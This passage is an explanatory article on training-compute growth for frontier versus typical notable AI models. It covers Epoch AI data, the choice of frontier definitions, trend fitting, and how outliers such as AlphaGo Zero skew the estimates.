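# Training compute growth of frontier AI models compared with typical notable models

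## What is being compared when frontier and typical models are set side by side?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers can use it to compare systems as different as an image classifier from 2010 and a chatbot from 2025. It has grown several-fold a year since about 2010, but the exact rate depends on which models are counted. Some analyses track the frontier, meaning either the largest model to date or the models that ranked among the five or ten largest when they were released. Others track the typical model, meaning the middle of a much wider group of "notable" models. Published growth rates are about 5x a year for the frontier and between 4x and 5x for notable models as a whole, a small difference that becomes large when compounded over several years.

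Most of the evidence comes from a public database of machine learning models going back to 1950, maintained by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. The database began as 123 milestone systems that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*.

### Training compute and how researchers estimate it

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. The counts are so large that they are written in powers of ten, so 1e25 FLOP means 10 to the power 25 operations. The usual convention, which Epoch AI describes in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, is to count the operations needed to train the final version of a system and exclude experiments and abandoned runs along the way. The database figure includes both pretraining (the long first phase on a large general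 dataset) and fine-tuning (shorter, later training for a particular use). If a developer built on an existing pretrained model, the figure also includes the compute used to train that model.

When a developer has not published a model's training compute, it has to be estimated. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page of the database's documentation, describes two main methods. The first is to count operations. For each piece of training data, each connection in the network takes about two operations in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, which adjusts the connections, for a total of six. For an ordinary language model, compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes over the data, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are fragments of words. The second method calculates compute from the hardware, as chips × time × peak speed × utilisation,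 where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach, typically 30 to 50% in large runs.

Epoch AI's *Records* gives training compute estimates from both methods for Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, so one can be checked against the other. Counting operations, based on 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, gives 8.4e23 FLOP. The hardware method, based on 1.72 million chip-hours at an assumed 40% utilisation, gives 7.7e23 FLOP.

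Few of the largest models are so well documented. Epoch AI labels an entry "Confident" if the 90% interval for its training compute extends a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" for a factor of 10 and "Speculative" for a factor of about 31. OpenAI's GPT-4 is labeled "Speculative" because its estimate rests on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. The database estimates 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4, so the 90% interval runs from about 7e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP.

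### Why the charts use a logarithmic scale

Errors of that size would ruin most measurements, and they are tolerable here only because the data span almost thirteen orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. The notable models in Epoch AI's trend for 2010 to 2025 range from 7.6e13 FLOP, for a small vision model from 2014, to 5.0e26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. On a linear axis one metre high with Grok 4 at the top, GPT-3, which was very large for 2020 at 3.1e23 FLOP, would sit about 0.6 millimetres above the bottom, and nearly all older models would be indistinguishable from zero.

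A logarithmic axis gives each tenfold step the same height, so that small and large models are both legible. It also turns growth by a constant factor into a straight line whose steepness is the growth rate. Three units for that steepness are in circulation, and they are interchangeable. If compute multiplies by g each year, then:

- growth in OOM a year = log10(g)
- doubling time in months = 12 × log10(2) / log10(g), or about 3.61 divided by the OOM a year

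If compute grows 5x a year (g = 5), it grows by log10(5) = 0.699 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year and doubles every 3.61 / 0.699 = 5.2 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, lists the same figures for frontier language models since 2020: 5x a year, 0.7 OOM a year, and a doubling every 5.2 months.

| Growth factor | OOM a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | 0.30 | 12.0 months |
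| 3x a year | 0.48 | 7.6 months |
| 4x a year | 0.60 | 6.0 months |
| 4.4x a year | 0.64 | 5.6 months |
| 5x a year | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| 10x a year | 1.00 | 3.6 months |

Growth factors with a decimal place are safer for comparing two trends than rounded slopes in orders of magnitude (OOM). A slope of "0.7 OOM a year" covers everything from about 4.5x to 5.6x a year, a range wide enough to hide much of the difference between frontier and typical growth. For 98 models from 2010 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues report a slope of 0.7 OOM a year and a doubling time of 5.6 months. Taken at face value, the slope implies growth of 5x a year, while the doubling time implies 4.4x, the figure Epoch AI later quoted for the same analysis.

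### What makes a model notable

"Typical" raises the question of what the model is typical of. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the documentation page with the entry rules, counts a model as notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training compute cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
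- more than one million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance, normally on a recognised benchmark;
- historical significance of an equivalent level;
- comparable notability in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

When a developer releases a family of models, the database generally includes the version with the most compute, though smaller versions can also be included if they are notable in their own right.

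The criteria for calling a model "notable" have changed over time. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, a 2024 report that is the source of many published growth rates, used a threshold of 1,000 citations and did not list training cost as a criterion. Two "notable model" trends from different years may therefore cover somewhat different sets of models, even aside from the newer models in the later one.

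In November 2026 the database held 3,731 models, according to Epoch AI's documentation. Of these, 1,128 met at least one notability criterion, and 1,429 had an estimate of training compute. A model needs both, plus a release date, to be included in a trend for notable models. When the database held a little over 2,700 models, only 428 from the period since 2010 qualified. The typical model in these comparisons is therefore the middle of a few hundred prominent and reasonably well-documented systems. It is a poor guide to the small models that companies and universities train every day, which Epoch AI acknowledges are less likely to meet the criteria or have public documentation.

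### What a fitted trend line measures

Nobody can read a growth rate straight off 428 scattered points. The standard tool is a log-linear fit: take the logarithm of each model's compute, plot it against the release date, and find the straight line that makes the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. In symbols,

log10(C) = α + β × t + ε

where C is training compute, t is the release date in years, α sets the height of the line, and ε is the distance by which a given model lies above or below it. The slope β is growth in OOM a year, and 10 to the power β is the growth factor.

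Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew 4.7x a year across the 428 notable models, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. The headline figure on the same page is 4.4x, which falls inside that interval. The fit has an R² of 0.60, which means that release date accounts for 60% of the variation in log compute. The rest is scatter among models of similar age, which can differ widely. In May 2024, Google DeepMind released GenCast, a notable weather model trained with 8.2e20 FLOP. Twelve days later, OpenAI released GPT-4o, another notable model, which used an estimated 3.8e25 FLOP, about 46,000 times as much.

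The confidence interval describes uncertainty in the slope, not this scatter. It shows how much the estimated growth rate might change if chance had supplied a different sample of models from the same process. For the 4.7x figure, Epoch AI calculated the interval from the standard error of the slope, a textbook formula based on the scatter and the number of points. For the rates in the 2024 report, it used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the existing models, with repeats allowed, refits the line to each sample, and takes the interval from the spread of the resulting slopes. The slope is less certain when the data cover a short period. For notable models from February 2022 to May 2024, the estimate was 4.4x a year with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x, which is too wide to rule out much of interest.

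Neither method accounts for bias in the data. If estimates for recent models are systematically too high, or if some kinds of model are missing, the line can be off by more than its interval implies.

### When the fit tracks the median

Most published "typical" growth rates are fits of this kind, which track the average of log compute. That average is not the same as the median compute of models from the same period, or their ordinary average compute.

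The ordinary average is the furthest from what most people would call typical. Rittmann, Neunhoeffer and Gschwend (2023), in *How to improve the substantive interpretation of regression results when the dependent variable is logged*, warn that researchers often confuse the mean with the median when they convert a logarithmic fit back to the original units. In their example, a model of log income predicts a median of about 90 and a mean of about 148 for a person with 20 years of education. When the logarithms follow a bell curve, the mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median, where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. Compute varies much more than income. With a spread of one order of magnitude (σ = 2.3), the mean would be 14 times the median, because a few very large runs would account for most of the total.

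The average of log compute is a much better guide to the typical model. If the logs are spread symmetrically around the trend line, whether or not they form a bell curve, their average equals their median, and converting the fitted line back to FLOP gives the median model. For example, if five models use 1e21, 1e22, 1e23, 1e24 and 1e25 FLOP, the average and median of the logs are both 23, so both methods put the typical model at 1e23 FLOP. If the smallest model used 1e18 FLOP instead, the median would stay the same, but the average log would drop to 22.4 and the fit would put the typical model at 2.5e22 FLOP, a quarter of the median.

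A lopsided spread doesn't distort growth rates as long as it stays equally lopsided. The lines for the median and the average log then have the same slope, with one a little above the other. The slopes differ when the shape of the spread changes over the years. If four of the original five models are replaced the following year by successors with 4x the compute, and the largest by one with 40x, the median grows by 4x, while the average log rises by 0.80, which corresponds to 6.3x.

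Frontier models are also notable models, so they are included in the sample used to fit the growth rate of the "typical" model. A surge in compute among the largest models raises this fitted rate even if the median doesn't change, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. A growing number of very small models would lower the fitted rate.

### The gap as a ratio

The gap between the frontier and the typical model is the frontier's training compute divided by the typical model's at the same date. If the frontier is at 1e25 FLOP and the typical model is at 1e23, the gap is a factor of 100. On a logarithmic chart, this gap is the vertical distance between the two lines, here two orders of magnitude.

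How it changes follows from the two growth factors. Let the frontier start at F and grow by a factor a each year, and let the typical model start at T and grow by a factor b. After t years,

gap = (F × a^t) / (T × b^t) = (F / T) × (a / b)^t

so the gap is multiplied by a/b every year. It widens if a is larger than b, holds steady if they are equal, and narrows if b is larger. The starting sizes drop out of the yearly change altogether.

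If frontier compute grows 5x a year and typical compute grows 4x, a/b is 1.25, so the gap widens by 25% each year and doubles in a little over three years. Over six years it grows by a factor of 1.25^6, or about 3.8, so a gap of 100x becomes about 380x. This result is sensitive to the growth rates. If typical compute grows 4.4x a year instead, which is well within the range of published estimates for notable models, the gap grows by a factor of only about 2.2 over six years.

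A claim that the gap is "widening" also needs to specify whether it means the ratio or the absolute difference in FLOP, because the two can move in opposite directions. If both groups grow at 4x a year from the same starting points, the ratio stays at 100, but the difference grows from 9.9e24 FLOP to about 4e25 after one year and keeps quadrupling. If the typical model grows at 5x while the frontier stays at 4x, the typical model is catching up and the ratio falls from 100 to 80 in the first year, but the difference still roughly quadruples. When both groups grow this fast, an increase in the absolute difference is almost inevitable, so it is almost no evidence of whether the typical model is keeping pace.

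## How can the compute frontier be defined?

The size of the gap depends on which models belong to the frontier, and researchers have used six rules for deciding this. Five compare a model's training compute with that of other models, and one compares it with a fixed number of FLOP. In the table, C is a model's training compute and M is the largest training compute of any model released before it.

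| Definition | A model counts if |
|---|---|
| Running maximum | C is greater than M |
| Close to the record | C is at least 10% of M |
| Top N at release | fewer than N earlier models used more compute |
| Residual above trend | its log compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean of models released around the same time |
| Within k OOM of the largest run | log10(C) is at least log10(M) − k |
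| Fixed threshold | C is above a set number, such as 1e23 or 1e25 FLOP |

### The running maximum

The compute frontier can be defined as a running maximum, the most compute used to train any model released up to a given date. It rises when a model sets a new record and stays flat in between. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* provides a series of this kind for notable models, with monthly values since 2010. This is the most literal reading of "frontier", and it gives a single number for any date without requiring a cut-off.

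The drawback is that the series depends on a few extreme models. After one exceptionally large training run, no model counts until a larger one appears, however fast the compute used for other models is growing. This happened after DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system, in 2017. In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) found that the compute of the largest training run grew by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings between 2015 and 2018. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The compute used to train language models grew quickly in those years, but it started so far below the record that little of this growth raised the record.

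Sevilla and colleagues warn against fitting trends to record-setting models for this reason. In an appendix, they fit the record-setters since 2016 with and without AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master. Leaving them out raises the number of record-setters from seven to nine, because models that used less compute than they did then count as records, and gives a doubling time of 7.5 months. When they are included, the doubling time is 8.5 months according to the appendix's table, or about a year according to its text.

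Estimation errors also push the running maximum upwards. If three models used about the same compute but the estimates are off by different amounts, the model whose compute is most overestimated sets the record.

A flat stretch in the running maximum is also hard to interpret, because growth may have paused or developers may have stopped publishing enough for anyone to estimate their largest runs. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released 14 months earlier, as the largest known training run. At 5x a year, the record should have grown about 6.5-fold in that time.

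### Models close to the largest run

A looser rule also includes models near the record. In *Scaling AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2023) tested whether growth at the top was slowing by keeping only the models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder (a cut-off one OOM below the record). Epoch AI's 2024 report describes these as models "within 10%" of the record holder's compute, which is misleading because, taken literally, it would require at least 90% of the record and exclude nearly everything except new records.

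The general version of this rule lets the user choose the width, k, in orders of magnitude. Setting k = 1 gives Lohn's rule. To qualify, a model needs about 32% of the record with k = 0.5 and 1% with k = 2.

To fit a trend, researchers apply the rule to each model once, as of its release date, and a model that qualifies stays in the group permanently. To identify which existing models are near the frontier today, they would compare each model with the current largest training run, so older models would drop out as the record rises. The number of models that qualify isn't fixed in advance, which makes the rule useful for measuring or forecasting how many models are near the frontier.

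Defining the frontier as all models within one order of magnitude of the largest model's compute, M, has the weakness that the threshold depends on a single model. An outlier or an overestimate raises it for every other model. Grok 4's estimated 5e26 FLOP puts the threshold at 5e25. In Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP, GPT-4.5 is just over that threshold at 6.4e25 and GPT-4o is under it at 3.8e25. If Grok 4's actual compute were half the estimate, the threshold would fall to 2.5e25 and GPT-4o would be included.

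### The top N at release

Under the top-N rule, a model counts as frontier if its training compute is among the N largest of all models released up to that day. It keeps that status even after larger models push it out of the top N. The threshold is the compute of the model currently in Nth place, so it rises as larger models appear and never falls.

An outlier distorts the frontier less here because it takes up only one place. With N = 10, one unusually large run means that the next model has to beat what used to be the ninth-largest model instead of the tenth-largest, which is usually a small step up. A run 1,000 times the previous record would raise the threshold no more than one that barely broke the record.

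The top-10 rule sets too low a threshold when large training runs are undisclosed, because smaller models take their places. It also ignores how much models differ in compute. If eleven companies train models with almost equal compute, one of them misses the top 10, but when there are few large training runs, a model with a hundredth of the record compute might qualify.

The rule also lets in ordinary models when the database has few entries. After removing low outliers, Sevilla and colleagues had only 26 models from 1952 to 2011 in the dataset for their 2022 paper, so a model could rank among the ten largest without being exceptional. If ordinary models get into the early frontier and only very large ones get in later, a line fitted through all of them is steeper than it should be. The later database includes more old models, which should reduce this problem, though it still has fewer models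 from 2010 than from 2024.

### The residual above trend

The residual definition asks whether a model is large for its time. It compares the model's log compute with the mean for models released nearby in time, and divides the difference by their standard deviation:

z = (log C − mean) / standard deviation

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues proposed classifying a model as "large-scale" if its z is at least 0.76. They first looked at the chart to decide which systems seemed to belong to a separate, larger group, then chose a cut-off that would select those systems automatically. They acknowledge this and that it leaves room for other interpretations of the data.

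If log compute were normally distributed, a cut-off of 0.76 would select the top 22% of models. In the paper's check for 2016 to 2022, it selects 20 of 83 models, or 24%. Unlike the running maximum or the top 10, this definition covers a roughly constant share of the database, so the number of frontier models grows as the database does, even if the added models are ordinary.

Other cut-offs were defensible. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 increases the number of large-scale models from 20 to 26, and a threshold of 0.54 increases it to 32. The paper lists 13 systems that could reasonably be classed as large-scale or not, including the language model Megatron-LM, the image generator DALL-E and the poker program Libratus.

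The width of the window is also unclear. The paper's appendix describes removing unusually small models using z-scores relative to models released within 1.5 years, and mentions a "similar methodology" for selecting large ones. The table of definitions in the same appendix gives 2 years. Epoch AI's 2024 report refers to "any 2 year period window", which could mean two years on either side or two years in total.

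The choice of window matters because the rule compares each model with models released both before and after it. A model can therefore qualify when it comes out and lose its place a year later, partly because of what other developers have released since. The result also depends on the smallest models in the window, which pull down the mean and usually widen the spread. One advantage of the rule is that an outlier stops affecting the results once it leaves the window, whereas under a record-based definition it affects them until another model exceeds it.

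### Fixed thresholds

The simplest rule is a fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI's data page uses "large-scale" for models above 1e23 FLOP, while the 2022 paper used it for models with high residuals. These are different groups, so the term is ambiguous without a definition.

A fixed threshold lets a developer tell whether its own model qualifies without knowing about other developers' models, which is one reason fixed thresholds suit regulation such as the EU AI Act. They can also work without a precise compute estimate. For example, Epoch AI gives no figure for GPT-4.1 but places it above 1e25 FLOP because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by the time of its release.

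A fixed threshold soon stops marking the frontier, though. If the compute used in the largest training run grows 5x a year, it reaches ten times any given threshold about 17 months after crossing it. In May 2024, 1e25 FLOP was still close to the top, since the largest models with estimates were GPT-4, at about 2e25, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra, at 5e25. In July 2025, Grok 4 used about 50 times the 1e25 threshold and about 5,000 times the 1e23 threshold. Epoch AI therefore notes that regulators who use such thresholds will have to deal with many models or raise the thresholds over time.

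### The definitions applied to twelve invented models

The twelve invented models below, released over four calendar years, show how the rules differ. The top-N rule uses N = 3 because the list is short. The rule based on distance from the largest run uses half an order of magnitude (k = 0.5), because k = 1 would repeat the 10% column. For the residual, each model's window includes the model itself and extends the stated time before and after its release, and standard deviations use the sample formula.

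| Model | Released | FLOP | log10 | Running maximum | At least 10% of record | Top 3 at release | Residual of 0.76 or more | Within 0.5 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Jan, year 1 | 3.2e22 | 22.5 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| B | May, year 1 | 1.0e21 | 21.0 | | | ✓ | | |
| C | Sep, year 1 | 7.9e22 | 22.9 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| D | Dec, year 1 | 3.2e21 | 21.5 | | | ✓ | | |
| E | Apr, year 2 | 2.5e23 | 23.4 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 1.5-year window only | ✓ |
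| F | Aug, year 2 | 1.6e23 | 23.2 | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| G | Dec, year 2 | 1.0e22 | 22.0 | | | | | |
| H | Apr, year 3 | 1.0e24 | 24.0 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| I | Aug, year 3 | 1.3e23 | 23.1 | | ✓ | | | |
| J | Nov, year 3 | 2.0e22 | 22.3 | | | | | |
| K | Mar, year 4 | 3.2e24 | 24.5 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| L | Jul, year 4 | 6.3e23 | 23.8 | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| **Total** | | | | 5 | 8 | 9 | 3 or 2 | 6 |

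Only models H and K qualify under every rule. B and D are tiny but make the top 3 because the database has almost no other models in year 1. Model I passes the 10% test, with 13% of the record, but ranks fourth, behind H, E and F.

The length of the residual window determines whether model E counts as a frontier model. With a 1.5-year window, its neighbours are A to I, whose log compute has a mean of 22.62 and a standard deviation of 0.96. E's z-score is (23.4 − 22.62) / 0.96 = 0.81, so it qualifies. A 2-year window adds J and K. K, released almost two years after E, is so large that it raises both the mean and the standard deviation, and E's score falls to about 0.6. E then no longer qualifies, even though it set a record when it came out.

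Which models count as frontier also depends on when the rule is applied. The 10% rule selects eight models if each is judged at its release, but only H, K and L if all are judged at the end of year 4, when the record is K's 3.2e24 FLOP.

Now suppose that in June of year 2, a company trains an extreme outlier, X, with 2.5e25 FLOP. This is 100 times the compute of E, the record holder at the time.

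| Definition | Models that drop out | Models selected, including X |
|---|---|---|
| Running maximum | H, K | A, C, E, X |
| At least 10% of record | F, H, I, L | A, C, E, X, K |
| Top 3 at release | L | A, B, C, D, E, X, F, H, K |
| Residual, 1.5-year window | E, H | X, K |
| Residual, 2-year window | H | X, K |
| Within 0.5 OOM | F, H, K | A, C, E, X |

The running maximum is flat from June of year 2 to the end of the list, even though the other large models keep growing. The 0.5 OOM rule does no better. The 10% rule readmits K after 21 months. The residual rule with a 1.5-year window drops E, even though E came before X. The top-3 rule drops only L, which falls from third place to fourth.

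Including X affects fitted growth more than these lists suggest. It raises a log-linear fit through the record-setters from 4.4x a year to more than 40x, because X is far above the earlier points and there are no later points to lower the fit. The fit through the top 3 rises from 5.4x to 9.0x a year, which is a much smaller change but not a negligible one. An outlier affects a fit by determining which other models qualify and by being an extreme point itself, and ranking only helps with the first problem.

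Small models create a different problem. If we remove X again and add three models of 1e21 FLOP each, released in February, May and September of year 3, the record, 10%, top 3 and 0.5 OOM columns don't change, because the new models are far below the frontier. But F and L now qualify under the residual rule with a 1.5-year window, because the models released around the same time are smaller on average. Adding forgotten small models to a database can therefore change which models count as frontier, even if the data on large models stays the same.

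### How Epoch AI changed its definition

In its 2024 report, Epoch AI dropped the residual rule and defined frontier models as those in the running top 10 by training compute. It described the new rule as simpler, less sensitive to outliers and to models with low compute, and closer to what its researchers intuitively considered a frontier model. The new rule gives noticeably faster growth than the old one on the same data.

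The argument about small models is convincing, because a small model can't affect a ranking of the largest ones unless the database is nearly empty. The argument about outliers is weaker, because Epoch AI still excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero when it looked for a slowdown in frontier growth in the same report, on the grounds that these two systems alone would distort the trend among the top 10. The old cut-off was also chosen to match intuition, so the appeal to intuition is more a change of mind about what a frontier model is than an independent reason.

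The choice of ten was fairly arbitrary, but the report found that the fitted growth rate was close to the top-10 figure for every N from 5 to 20. The choice of N within this range therefore matters little for estimating the growth rate alone, at least over the period to May 2024.

The top 10 remained the general definition for more than two years. Epoch AI's changelog records that the criterion for the frontier label was "clarified" in May 2025, but does not explain how. Its database page, *Data on AI Models*, gave the top 10 in September 2025 and still did on 28 July 2026, as did its documentation on 19 June 2026. By 23 November 2026, the database page defined frontier models as the top 5 at release. The page gives neither an exact date nor a reason for the change.

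Epoch AI may have changed its general definition to match its work on language models, which already used the top 5, but this is a guess. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, available by August 2025, first filters the database to language models and then takes those that ranked in the top 5 when published. Epoch AI also uses the top 5 in its analysis of how long frontier training runs last. Its dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, describes the 5x-a-year trend as growth among "top-5 models".

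The order of the filters matters in the language-model version. A model can rank in the top 5 among language models without being in the top 5 overall, and this would have been common before language models caught up with the largest systems around 2020. "Top 5" may therefore refer to different sets of models on the dashboard and the data page, especially in the early years.

Moving from the top 10 models to the top 5 also tends to widen the measured gap between frontier and typical models, even if growth rates barely change. The five largest models at any time are larger on average than the ten largest, so a line through the top 5 should sit higher on the chart. A gap measured against the top 5 in late 2026 will therefore tend to be wider than one measured against the top 10 a few months earlier, even if no developer has trained a larger model in the meantime.

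## Why did the 2022 study find the largest models growing more slowly than the rest?

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues reported that the training compute of the largest AI models was doubling every 9.9 months (2.3x a year), compared with every 5.7 months (4.3x a year) for ordinary notable models, so the gap between the two groups was shrinking. In 2024, Epoch AI reported that frontier models were growing faster than notable models as a whole. By then, Epoch AI had more data and had also changed its definition of the frontier. Under the old definition, the largest models still grew slightly more slowly, even with the added data.

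### How the study split its models

The 2022 dataset covers models from 1952 to February 2022. To qualify, a model had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also needed more than 1,000 citations or another sign of importance, such as use in a well-known product. Models from 2020 onward had not had time to collect citations, so the authors chose those by judgement. They then removed models trained with unusually little compute for their time, many of them from new areas such as poker and hide-and-seek. This left 98 models released since 2010.

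The authors divided this history into three eras. Until about 2010, compute doubled roughly every 21 months, close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Compute then began doubling about every six months. In late 2015, a separate group of much larger models began to appear, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. The authors called these models "large-scale" and the rest "regular-scale".

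Sevilla and colleagues separated the two groups by applying the residual rule, with its cut-off of 0.76 standard deviations, to models from about 2016 onward. The large-scale group has 16, 19 or 20 members depending on the table, and its doubling time varies between 9.9 and 10.7 months. In an online summary of the paper, they described the three eras as one of its "more speculative contributions".

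The confidence intervals come from a bootstrap with 1,000 resamples. In each one, the authors also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2, to allow for errors in the estimates. That range is optimistic compared with the current database, where even a "Confident" estimate can be off by a factor of 3. Using a wider range would make little difference to the slopes, though, because compute varies by far more than that among models of the same age. The bigger problem is the small sample of 16 large models, which gives a 95% interval for their doubling time of 7.7 to 17.1 months, or growth of 2.9x down to 1.6x a year.

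### A gap that shrank from 1,300-fold to 30-fold

The fairest comparison covers 2016 to 2022, when both groups existed. The start and end values below are consistent with the fitted slopes, so they describe the trend lines, not individual models.

| Group | Models | Start (FLOP) | End (FLOP) | Doubling time | Growth a year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular-scale | 60 | 3e18 | 2e22 | 5.9 months | 4.1x (2.9x to 6.6x) |
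| Large-scale | 19 | 4e21 | 6e23 | 10.7 months | 2.2x (1.4x to 2.9x) |
| All models | 79 | 1e19 | 5e22 | 6.7 months | 3.5x (2.3x to 5.5x) |

At the start of 2016, the ratio of the largest models' training compute to that of the rest was 4e21 / 3e18, or about 1,300. By early 2022 it was 6e23 / 2e22, or 30. The paper rounds each value to one significant figure, so the first ratio could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 1,800 and the second from about 22 to 43, but the gap narrows greatly in every case. The growth rates give a similar result, since they multiply the ratio by 2.2/4.1, or about 0.53, each year, which reduces it from 1,300 to about 29 over six years.

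The narrowing gap may explain why the paper describes the size of the jump inconsistently. Its abstract gives 10 to 100 times the compute of other models, which fits the end of the period, while its conclusion gives 100 to 1,000 times, which fits the start. The paper's headline table can't resolve the difference, because it ends the regular-scale line at 2e18 FLOP, a level that a line with that slope would have reached in 2015. Dividing the table's two end values gives a gap of 400,000 times.

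Sevilla and colleagues warned that the slower growth of large-scale models might be noise. The intervals for the two groups' growth rates only just meet, at 2.9x a year, which makes that less likely. But the intervals don't account for uncertainty in how the models were divided into the two groups, and the result depends heavily on that division.

The gap could not have kept narrowing at this speed. The two trend lines would have met in about 2027, but large-scale models are by definition well above the average for their time. The largest models also soon grew faster than the study's trend. Growth of 2.3x a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 would have brought the largest model to about 6e24 FLOP by December 2023. Gemini Ultra, which Google DeepMind released that month, used an estimated 5e25 FLOP, about eight times as much.

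### Two Go programs that bend the trend

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both published in 2017, used so much compute for their time that they distort almost any trend line fitted to the largest models. According to *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), they were the first models above 1e23 FLOP and used more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model. The next model to use a similar amount of compute, Google's chatbot Meena, came out in 2020.

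Most of AlphaGo Zero's training compute went into playing games, and very little into learning from them. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* describes how AlphaGo Zero started from random play and trained against itself for about 40 days, over 29 million games. It chose each move by running 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and each simulation normally required the neural network to evaluate a new position. Even at 100 moves a game, that comes to about 4.6 trillion evaluations. The network learned from 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions, or about 6.3 billion positions. If learning from a position takes three times as much compute as evaluating one, learning accounted for less than 1% of the compute.

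AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and architecture, but with human game data and features. It beat the strongest professional players 60–0 in online games in January 2017.

Few other developers were spending this much. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar (DeepMind's 2019 program for playing StarCraft II), and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. If these are even approximately right, AlphaGo Zero, the earliest of the three, was also the most expensive.

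How much an outlier changes a growth rate depends on its date as well as its size. The slope of a log-linear fit is

β = Σ (t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ (t − t̄)²

where t is a model's release date, y is its log compute, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models in the fit. An unusually large model near the end of the period raises the slope, and one near the start lowers it. A model in the middle has t close to t̄, so it barely affects the slope however large it is.

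The Go programs lower the growth rate in the 2022 study because they fall near the start of its large-scale period. In Epoch AI's 2024 fit to the top 10 models, they fall near the middle of a period that runs from 2010 to May 2024, and growth is 5.3x a year with or without them. They do affect the result when the fit allows the growth rate to change partway through. Epoch AI found that the best place for that change is around 2018, just after the two programs came out. Including them raises the fitted line at that point, which makes earlier growth look faster and cuts the later growth rate from 4.2x to 3.3x a year.

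### Why earlier estimates disagreed so much

The best-known earlier estimates also differ on either side of 2017 and 2018. Amodei and Hernandez found in *AI and Compute*, a 2018 post for OpenAI, that compute had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, or growing more than 10x a year. Three years later, Lyzhov found that compute growth for the largest models had almost stopped. He calculated that staying on the OpenAI trend would have required an experiment with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

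Amodei and Hernandez chose 15 systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough information available to estimate that compute. They listed several important results that used little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most later language models, but left them out of the trend. Their trend line starts with AlexNet, an image classifier trained on two graphics chips in 2012, and ends with AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero. In the 2022 study's terms, it starts among regular-scale models and ends among large-scale ones, so its growth rate includes the jump between the two groups.

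Lyzhov's comparison starts roughly where "AI and Compute" ends, with AlphaGo Zero. That model had already used so much compute that GPT-3, more than two and a half years later, used only 1.5 times as much, which is growth of about 17% a year. Having the outlier at the end of one analysis and the start of the other is enough to make growth look explosive in the first and stalled in the second.

Sevilla and colleagues tested this by splitting their data at the release of AlphaZero in December 2017. The table gives the doubling time in months for each group, with the number of models in brackets. For large-scale models, the first and last rows start in September 2015.

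| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 (31) | 4.5 (24) | 3.0 (7) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 (62) | 4.2 (47) | 8.7 (15) |
| Whole period | 5.7 (93) | 5.7 (72) | 10.7 (19) |

Sevilla and colleagues found almost the same rate as Amodei and Hernandez, a doubling every 3.7 months, over roughly the same years and with twice as many models, so the earlier post described its own period reasonably well. They argue that either the longer period or the separation of large-scale models is enough to explain why their overall result is slower. The table supports the first explanation better, because extending the period raises the doubling time from 3.7 to 5.7 months, while removing the large models raises it only to 4.5.

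Growth is faster in each half than over the whole period in every column, because the fitted trend drops between the halves. The line through the earlier large-scale models ends at 3e23 FLOP in December 2017, and the line through the later ones starts at 1e22 FLOP, thirty times lower. Fitting the halves separately leaves that drop out of both growth rates. With samples this small, the choice of start and end dates can affect the growth rate more than any change in compute between them.

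The authors considered whether these numbers showed one trend that slowed after 2017 or a second trend of large-scale models that split off in 2015. They favoured the second reading because the single trend had failed to predict what came after 2017, and because they thought a sharp change in funding explained the larger models. There were only seven large models before the break, which is not much evidence for either reading.

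The Go programs do not fully explain the slow growth at the top. Both came out before December 2017, yet after that date large-scale compute still doubled only every 8.7 months (2.6x a year), while regular-scale compute doubled every 4.2 months. Part of the difference was probably language models catching up. Their compute started low and doubled every 4.8 months (5.7x a year) between 2009 and 2022. The authors suggested other causes, including a chip shortage and limited budgets.

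### Record-setters and other cut-offs

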